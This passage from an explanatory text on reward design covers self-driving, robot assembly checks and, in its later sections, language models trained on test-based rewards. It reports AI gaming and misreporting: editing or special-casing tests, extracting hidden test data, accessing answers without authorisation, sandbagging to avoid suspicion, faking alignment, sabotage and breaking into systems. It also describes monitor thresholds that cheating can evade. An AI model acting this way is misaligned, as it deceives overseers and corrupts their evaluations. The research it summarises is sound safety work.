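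Even the improved policy was much less safe than a human driver. It caused 62 collisions in 10,000 scenarios lasting at most nine seconds each, or at least one for every 24 minutes of driving. The recorded road users couldn't react to it, which probably made the collision rate higher than it would be in real traffic. Still, half an hour of examples improved behaviour that would otherwise have required many extra reward terms. *SPACeR* (2025) uses the same idea with a much larger model of human driving.

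The reward terms themselves fall short on traffic rules. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a car. Their policies scored about 30 on a CARLA benchmark where GIGAFLOW had scored 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size and had far less training, so the reward doesn't explain the whole gap.

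Their simulator drew each traffic light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it on red. One policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. GIGAFLOW had apparently used a very similar reward, yet it rarely ran red lights, so a policy doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole in its reward.

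The reward did not cover giving way. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the result in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions but not which car had priority. At crosswalks, it stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time.

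Some of these faults are easy to repair. A penalty for being inside the junction on red would remove the benefit of using the oncoming lane. Failure to yield is harder to fix, because Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded. A car that slows may be yielding, turning or reacting to something else, and one that never slows may have had no one to yield to. Sisask and colleagues suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers, so that the car can learn to yield without anyone having to define yielding.

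## Assembly: recognising that the task is done

A person can usually tell at a glance whether a part is in its socket, but a robot has to work it out from sensors, none of which is reliable on its own. Joint sensors give the position of the gripper, but the part may have slipped between its fingers. The force on the arm rises both when the part reaches the bottom of the socket and when it jams on the rim. A camera shows the part directly, but the gripper can block the view.

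Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* with a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box. When they rewarded it for bringing its gripper close to the right final position, the gripper moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth over the box.

### False passes and false failures

A *success check* is the sensor, trained classifier, test suite or person that determines at the end whether the robot has done the task. It can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* rewards a failed attempt, and a *false failure* withholds the reward from a successful one.

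False passes do the most damage early in training, when nearly every attempt fails. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed, and that the check passes every success but also 2% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and 980 fail, and the check passes about 20 of the failures (0.02 × 980 = 19.6). About half of the rewarded attempts are therefore failures, even though the check classified 98% of all attempts correctly.

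The effect of further training depends on why those 20 failures passed. If the check's errors are random, seating the part is still the only behaviour that earns the reward every time. But if the gripper tilted in all 20 and hid the gap under the part from the camera, tilting also earns the reward every time. Training then makes both more likely at about the same rate, and tilting takes less precision, so the robot may well settle on it. If it does, nearly every failure will be a tilt, and a check that used to pass 2% of failures will pass almost all of them.

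The problem is smaller when the robot succeeds more often at the start. If half of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the same check passes 500 successes and 10 failures. Demonstrations therefore make the robot's early rewards more trustworthy, as well as helping it find its first success.

Frequent checking has the opposite effect. A robot often runs the check on every camera image, and a single pass is enough to earn the reward. With 100 images per attempt and a false-pass rate of 0.1% per image, about 10% of failed attempts would earn a reward if the errors were independent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The true figure would be lower because consecutive images look alike, so errors tend to cluster.

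False failures mainly slow learning, because they hide some successes. They can also distort what the robot learns. For example, if glare makes the check reject parts inserted from the left, the robot will learn to insert them from the right.

### The brick that the robot turned over

A check can measure the wrong thing even when its measurements are perfect. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacked bricks alone, so the team added smaller rewards, including one for grasping. The program inferred a grasp from the brick's position, since a brick 3 centimetres above the table could only be there if the arm was holding it.

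In one version, the program calculated this reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Retellings usually place that point on the underside, which rises when the brick turns upside down.

With other versions of the reward, the arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible, or kept hold of the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. When Popov and colleagues started episodes at points along successful trajectories, the arm learned to stack with only the final reward, and the grasping check became unnecessary.

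### Learning the check from pictures

A designer can train a classifier on images of finished and unfinished work instead of writing a check by hand. The classifier is a network that estimates the probability p that an image shows success. The reward is then log p, or 1 whenever p exceeds a threshold.

The classifier is reliable only for images like those in its training set, but reinforcement learning pushes the robot towards whatever scores highly, including images unlike any in that set. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives the example of a robot that had to push an object onto a marker. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that the classifier's examples of failure did not include, and the classifier assigned a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. To rule this out in advance, a designer would need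 examples of failure from every situation the robot could reach.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, used the robot's own behaviour to supply those examples. Their method, VICE, needs only examples of success from the designer and repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy.
2. The algorithm trains the classifier to tell the designer's examples from the states the robot has just visited, all of which it labels as failures.
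3. It trains the policy using the updated classifier as the reward.

If the robot finds a pose that fools the classifier, the pose fills the next batch of failures and its score drops. Every attempt is labelled a failure, even those that succeed, but successes also appear among the designer's examples, which keeps their score from falling as far. Suppose a simple classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from the designer and the robot, and all the designer's images show a seated part. If 10% of the robot's images also show a seated part, the classifier should score such an image 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. If all of the robot's images do, the score is still 0.5. A pose that fools the classifier never appears among the designer's images, so its score falls towards 0 however often the robot adopts it.

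Fu and colleagues tested VICE only in simulation. A four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal three metres away stopped 2.7 metres short on average with a fixed classifier and 0.6 metres short with VICE. VICE also did better than an exact reward given only inside the goal region, probably because its scores rise gradually as the robot approaches. But VICE needed 500 examples of success for this task, and 10,000 for one in which an arm guided by camera images pushed an object.

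Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 80 by asking a person for occasional labels. At regular intervals, their program showed the person the image that the classifier had scored highest since the last query, and the person labelled it as a success or not. Choosing the images that the classifier was least sure of worked less well, because the images that mislead the robot are the ones with high scores. The person labelled at most one image in about 250. The table gives success rates on a real robot arm after one and a half to four hours of practice, each based on ten trials.

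| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | VICE with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in a gap on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 100% |

These labels correct the classifier's mistakes, but they can't add information missing from its 84-by-84-pixel images. If an image covers 40 centimetres of table, each pixel covers about 5 millimetres, which is adequate for a mug but far too coarse for an electrical connector.

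An imperfect classifier is less risky when the robot learns from a fixed set of recordings, because the robot can't try new actions and discover ones that the classifier mistakes for success. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers for a simulated arm on a few hundred recordings per task. Each recording contained a success, but the time it happened wasn't marked. They first labelled the early part of each recording as unsolved and the rest as solved, then used two classifiers to correct each other's labels. The classifiers still made mistakes, but in several cases the resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained with the true reward.

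### Circuit boards, shelves and a timing belt

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robots in precise assembly, using a learned classifier to judge from images whether the task was done. In their system, HIL-SERL, a human operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure for training the classifier, and adds more where it makes mistakes. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. While the robot practises, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck, often at first and eventually not at all.

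| Task | Hours of training | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Mount the top panel of an IKEA shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

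Each figure comes from 100 trials, and the imitation policies received a comparable amount of human help. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, which would be high for a production line.

The robots depended on the operator's demonstrations and corrections. Without either, the success rate was 0% on all three tasks the team tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task.

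The operator's help may also explain why the robots didn't learn to fool their classifiers, which were 95% to 99% accurate on test images. True successes became common before the robots had much time to find false ones. The accuracy figures alone don't show that the classifiers were hard to fool, because they combine false passes with false failures. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, a classifier that rejected everything would be 83% accurate.

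A person instead judged each attempt at one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The definition of success was sometimes a compromise. A memory card counted as inserted once it was fully in the slot, even though it was not yet locked, because a locked card would have been harder to remove for the next attempt. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a final push to lock the card in place.

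### Human verdicts on longer jobs

In π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model of the same name for longer jobs, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. People judged success by rating each attempt on several measures of quality, and the team combined the ratings into one success label.

The label determines the rewards for the whole attempt. Every step before the last gets −1, and the last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. A successful attempt's return is therefore minus the number of steps it took. A critic learns to predict the remaining return, scaled to between −1 and 0, from the camera images.

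Changes in this prediction show which actions helped, much as in RUDDER. Suppose the value is −0.40 and the robot makes a fold that takes 0.05 units of time on the same scale. If the value is then −0.30, the fold's advantage is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.05, because the value rose by more than the time spent. If the robot instead crushes a flap in the same time and the value drops to −0.60, the advantage is −0.25. The algorithm marks each recorded action as good or bad by comparing its advantage with a threshold. It trains the policy to reproduce all the actions, with the mark as an extra input, and sets that input to "good" when the robot is deployed.

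The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks. For box assembly, the team added demonstrations of that task and two rounds of practice. Each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an operator could step in. The algorithm marked every human correction as good. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after one round but had doubled after two. The robot then folded and labelled boxes correctly within a ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, and most failures came from running out of time.

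In a T-shirt-folding experiment, the robot often left the collar facing down, so the team counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, 97% of folds met this standard. Training can thus remove a fault quickly once raters mark it as a failure. But a sticker that peels off the next day, or a box that gives way under a load, may look perfect when the attempt ends and so be labelled a success.

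### Results from 2026

The broadest recent result uses only a pass/fail reward. *AlphaNIST* (2026) trained a single policy on all 20 tasks of a standard assembly board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which include fitting pegs into holes, gears onto shafts and nuts onto bolts. The policy succeeded 98.2% of the time overall, and apparently no earlier learning method had solved every task on one of these boards. Training started from a large store of partly assembled states, chosen according to past success, and practising different parts together made the sparse reward easier to learn from.

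A simulator makes completion much easier to check because it tracks the position of every part. *Play2Perfect* (2026) takes the parts' final positions from the engineering drawing and rewards the robot for moving the parts there. It finds a workable order of assembly by taking the finished product apart in simulation and reversing the steps. Using simulated positions avoids camera errors, but the reward still measures only position.

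On real robots, learned classifiers remain common. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four tasks, because a seated memory card and a seated electrical busbar look different, and gives a reward of 1 when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. Raising such a threshold reduces false passes but increases false failures. Human help also remains common. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five real tasks with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections.

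*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes a robot that had to pick up a component by suction, begin inserting it and then seat it fully. The complete system, trained with human corrections, succeeded at every stage in all 100 unaided test runs. Without those corrections, the robot began the insertion in 94% of runs but fully seated only 81% of those components, so about 76% of runs succeeded. HIL-SERL succeeded in about 82%. A check that looked only for the start of insertion would have missed most of the failures in the version trained without corrections.

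Learned rewards can also track progress before the task is complete. *Event2Reward* (2026) raised average success on three precise insertion tasks to 60.0% after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8% for the best rival learned reward. Its reward models stayed fixed while the robots practised, so with much longer training the robots might learn to exploit them, as they might with a fixed classifier.

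All these percentages depend on how strict the check is. In *RoboBuilder*, Blukis, Khorrami and Tremblay (2026) criticise tests that count an object as placed when it lands anywhere in a region centimetres wide. They built an assembly benchmark that requires millimetre precision. On its short tasks, GPT 6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, succeeded 1.8% of the time when parts had to be within 1 millimetre.

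### Damage that passes the check

A success check with tighter tolerances still doesn't detect a cracked contact. Luo and colleagues note that a robot has to insert a solid-state drive gently at first to avoid damaging its contact pins. Their policy received force readings, but the classifier received only camera images, so a rough insertion that looked the same as a gentle one earned the same reward.

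The reward also favoured speed. In the memory-card task, the discount factor was 0.97 for each tenth of a second. A success after 4.8 seconds, the average for HIL-SERL, was worth 0.23 at the start of the attempt, while one after 8.3 seconds, the average for imitation, was worth 0.08. The arm's low-level controller was the main protection against damage, because it limited how hard the arm could push. The team also switched on the assembled computer, and it started, which showed that the connections worked at the time but not how much wear the contacts had suffered.

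A small risk of damage can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a fast policy always passes the camera check but cracks a contact 5% of the time, while a slow one passes 98% of the time and never cracks anything. The slow policy produces more good parts, 98% against 95%, but the fast one earns more reward because it passes the check more often.

One remedy is to include force in the check. A brief spike in force doesn't show in the final image, so the program has to store the highest force reached during the attempt. Another remedy is to test some finished parts electrically. If the designer tests one part in ten, the fast policy receives the penalty on an average of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of its attempts, so a penalty above 4 for each cracked contact makes the slow policy better. But the robot would rarely experience that penalty. The memory-card training involved at least 320 attempts,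 and in that many fast insertions the tests would find only one or two cracks.

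## Language models rewarded for final answers and passing tests

A computer can check a sum by comparing the answer with a stored one, or a program by running it on test cases, without cameras or force sensors. Engineers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and most of the language-model experiments described so far used it. But the checks cover only the final answer or the behaviour the tests exercise, so a model can also get the reward by luck or by tampering with the check.

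### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The team gave the pretrained model no worked solutions to imitate before this training began. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Each attempt consisted of reasoning followed by an answer.
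2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one. In programming, it ran the code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format.
3. The GRPO algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for their question. A cap on the size of each change and a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model kept training stable.

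If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, then, leaving aside the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, it scores about 3.9 and the others about −0.3.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Nobody had rewarded these habits directly, but they led to more correct answers.

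*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later algorithms that changed the details but still depend mainly on the final result. Dr. GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation, so the single correct attempt in the example would get 0.94 instead of 3.9. DAPO leaves out questions on which every attempt failed.

### Rules or a learned judge

DeepSeek used fixed rules for these problems instead of training a second network to judge the reasoning. It said models learn to exploit such networks during large-scale reinforcement learning, as the robots did with fixed image classifiers. Retraining the network to keep up with new exploits would also take a lot of computing and complicate the process.

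The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the team first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate, but people preferred the result.

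No simple rule can score an essay or a piece of advice, so DeepSeek trained models to score responses to general requests. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which was more helpful, and another on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards based on preferences only in the final 400, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

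*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a later incident at OpenAI in which a learned judge gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this judge learned to mention these creatures, and new models whose training included those outputs picked up the habit too.

### Right answers from wrong programs

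Fixed rules have a different weakness, which researchers studied before reasoning models existed. Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, trained a system to answer questions about tables by writing short programs. It earned 1 if the program's answer was correct and 0 otherwise. One question was which nation had won the most silver medals, and the table began like this:

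| Rank | Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | Great Britain | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | China | 8 | 11 |

The right program finds the row with the most silver medals. Two other programs, one that finds the row with the most gold medals and one that finds the top-ranked nation, also answer "USA", so all three earn the full reward. If the United States had won 10 silver medals instead of 12, the correct answer would be China, and the other two programs would be wrong.

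Agarwal and colleagues built small mazes to measure the harm from such accidents. A learner had to follow written directions to a goal while avoiding traps. They trained some learners on only the correct routes, and others on those routes plus some that reached the goal without following the directions.

| Training examples | Success in new mazes |
|---|---|
| Correct routes only | 92.6% |
| Correct routes and accidental successes | 69.8% |
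| The same mixture, with a learned extra reward | 74.5% |

All the learners succeeded almost every time in the training mazes, so the training score gave no sign of the problem.

The extra reward in the last row is their remedy. It applies only to successful attempts:

extra reward = (weighted sum of the attempt's features) × (1 if it succeeded, 0 if not)

For the table questions, the features include the program's length and how well it matches the words in the question. The algorithm takes a training step with the current weights, measures the updated policy's performance on questions held back from training, and adjusts the weights to improve it. The same imperfect check scores the held-back questions, but a program that got one answer right by accident is less likely to be right on a different table. The learned weights favoured short programs that mentioned the same things as the question.

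The complete method raised accuracy from 42.9% to 44.1% on one set of table questions and from 72.4% to 74.8% on another. Much of the second gain came from a better search for successful programs. That search reached 74.2% without the learned reward. The learned reward added 0.8 points on the first set and 0.6 on the second.

Agarwal and colleagues note that accidental success is a smaller problem when a program has to match several examples. If a wrong program has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, it has about a 3% chance of passing all of five tests and a 0.1% chance of passing all of ten. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because a program based on one misunderstanding can pass many similar tests. Extra tests also don't protect against a model that can rewrite the test file.

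### Coding agents that change or evade the tests

Besides deleting the failing tests, a coding agent can mark them to be skipped, or write a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Programmers call this last trick *special-casing*.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that, in its evaluations, leading models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the task's set-up to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it, so they did not seem to have misunderstood their instructions.

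Asking for honest work in the prompt does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In a test included in MIRI's overview, the model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer had probably intended.

Measuring how often agents cheat is difficult because someone has to distinguish unusual solutions from fraudulent ones. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing coding tasks so that nobody can pass the tests honestly. For example, the instructions might say that a function should round 2.5 up to 3, while a test checks for 2. An honest agent would report the conflict, so any pass counts as cheating. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally cheated more.

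These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because agents can't succeed at an impossible task without cheating. They are still useful, since real test suites contain mistakes and users ask for things that can't be done.

Agents also cheated on tasks that could be solved without cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. If 50 of 100 runs pass and 16% of those passes came from cheating, the true success rate is 42%.

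*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several later reports of more elaborate cheating. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test suite. METR detected cheating more often in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In another, a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

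### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave in other ways. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake agreement with its training goals and cooperate with malicious users. When working as a coding agent, it attempted sabotage, including of the code for the study itself.

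One possible explanation is that the model learned a general lesson from the rewards, such as to get what it can regardless of what its developers want. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers had taught the model about the exploits beforehand. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests, but such tests could easily miss misbehaviour that appears only when the model works as an agent.

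A partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means stating in the training prompt that the exploit is allowed. Using the exploit is then no longer disobedient, so training is less likely to teach the model to associate reward with disobedience. Højmark and colleagues note that this reduces the spread of misbehaviour, but that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found related effects in four controlled environments. Models learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that an automatic measure rewarded, and to alter a score field they could access. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer who tracked only performance would not have noticed the problem. Some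 shortcuts also persisted or spread during further training.

Training might spread good behaviour in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, and studied whether the improvement carried over to situations outside the training set.

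### Do models learn to pursue the score itself?

A model can score well without any concept of a score, because it may only have acquired habits that earned rewards in training, such as deleting tests. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, investigated a broader tendency that they call *reward-seeking*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its work.

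Ordinary tests can't detect this tendency when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then do the same thing. The team therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. These described a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

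(share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (the same share when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A model that follows users would score below zero, and one that follows the grader above zero. Opposing the two preferences matters because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a well-intentioned model might have inferred that users wanted comprehensions too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would also have been less reliable, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

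To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most cases, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four sets of coding tasks, perhaps because the original model already tended to do so.

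The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Conflicts between those other authorities changed the models' behaviour much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

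The team then tested whether a model would keep a promise, which matters more than its programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
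| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. In the simplest programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the first model and from 2 to 15 for the second. The invented documents never mentioned test files, which suggests the models had learned something broader than one exploit. The second model's figures are harder to interpret because it came from another company and may never have treated OpenAI's leadership as an authority.

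These experiments are good evidence that outcome training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader, but weaker evidence that the model values a high score for its own sake. It might instead pursue a high score to protect some other goal, and the definition deliberately covers both motives. Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence of a trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and that training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The released o3 had further training that these versions lacked.

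Models can take the grader into account without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning referred to grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

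### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model starts with a useful habit for each of 20 kinds of task, such as a particular way to satisfy one style of test. The odds that it uses each habit are 1 in 100. It also has a general strategy of working out what the grader checks, but the odds that it uses this strategy are only 1 in a million. Each round of training doubles the odds of any behavior that earned a reward.

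After 20 rounds on one kind of task, the odds of the habit for that task and the odds of the general strategy have both doubled 20 times, so the habit's odds are still 10,000 times as high. If the 20 rounds instead cover 20 kinds of task, each habit's odds have doubled only once, to 1 in 50. The strategy's odds have still doubled 20 times, because it works on all 20 kinds, and are now about even.

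This is a simplified picture, but two mathematical studies reach similar conclusions. In the toy model used in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant however rare it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

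Developers vary their training tasks because a model trained on one kind of problem may do badly on others. The prediction implies that this variety could also encourage a model to study its grader. It assumes that studying the grader raises the model's score, since a strategy that takes effort without raising the score would not spread in this way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answers.

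### What better checks can do

In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 also broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is some encouraging evidence that even a strongly reward-seeking model may behave well if the check rewards the right behavior and the model believes that the check applies. It is difficult to write such a check, and to predict what the model will do when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

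Designers can close some loopholes directly. If they run the final tests from a clean copy of the original test files, an agent gains nothing by editing those files. Hidden tests catch special-casing, because a program that stores the answers to ten visible tests will fail on an eleventh input. These tests also have to stay hidden while the agent works, since GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract information through intermediate submissions.

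Suppose an agent can fix a bug honestly 30% of the time, while cheating always passes the tests unless a monitor catches it. If a caught cheat scores 0, the same as any failure, cheating returns 1 − d on average, where d is the monitor's detection rate. Honest work pays better only if d is above 70%. If a caught cheat scores −1 instead, cheating returns

(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

and honest work pays better once d exceeds 35%.

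On harder tasks, the monitor must catch a larger share of cheats to deter cheating. If the agent cannot fix the bug honestly, a score of 0 for caught cheats never makes cheating worse than an honest attempt, and a score of −1 does so only if the monitor catches more than half of them. Designers can also remove impossible tasks from training, or reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. They would need to check those reports, because an agent might otherwise report every difficult task as impossible.

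Penalties also give the model an incentive to avoid detection, and penalising what it writes in its reasoning can hide the evidence without stopping the cheating. The problem may persist as models improve. METR found its highest rate of detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, a year after its first report on the subject, though better detection may partly explain the increase.

### Tasks that no program can check

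DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, trained only on checkable problems, had limited ability to write and to answer open-ended questions. Reasoning learned in mathematics may help with a legal argument or a business plan, but a model doesn't learn what makes either one good from the mathematical reward.

METR's report on early 2026 found a similar divide among much more capable agents, which did noticeably worse on tasks without a score they could steadily improve. On these tasks, they made serious errors, found reasons to do an easier version of the task, and exaggerated what they had achieved. One would expect this behavior from a model rewarded in training for work that looked finished. But people also judge poorly when they get little feedback, so the pattern alone doesn't show that outcome training caused it.

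Models have improved since then, but the tests of AI ability that they designed for METR were still of no use to its staff. There is no answer key for designing a good test. This also makes it harder to tell how far behind models are on such work, because measuring progress requires the same judgement that training lacks.

Developers can turn part of an open-ended task into a checkable one. For a research report, a program can confirm that the cited papers exist and that the calculations give the stated results. A report can pass both checks and still answer the wrong question.

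## Should reward go to the result or to the steps?

If a finished report answers the wrong question, someone could have spotted the mistake early by reading the plan. This is a reason to judge a system's steps as well as its results. The standard textbooks, however, advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the method to the learner. Some AI safety researchers recommend nearly the opposite, rewarding steps that a person approves of and giving less weight to the outcome.

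### The argument for rewarding results

The textbook argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers usually know what they want better than they know how to get it.
2. A reward for using a particular method is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.
3. Strong optimisation exploits any difference between a proxy and the goal.
4. Designers should therefore reward only results.

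Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can get more reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. A reward for a clean floor removes this incentive. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make the same point about chess in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. A program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

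The 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol supports the claim that designers know the goal better than the method. AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a human judge could not have predicted how good the move was. If experts had scored AlphaGo's moves one at a time during training, they would have discouraged moves like it.

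The claim is weaker for driving. Passengers and other road users know a lot about how they want a car to behave, such as keeping to the correct side of the road and giving way. Rewarding this behavior captures part of what people want from the trip, as well as guiding the car to its destination.

There is good evidence that learners exploit proxies. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets along the course earned points. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that if the learner can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy that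 distinguishes between policies is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, but most bonuses for intermediate steps don't.

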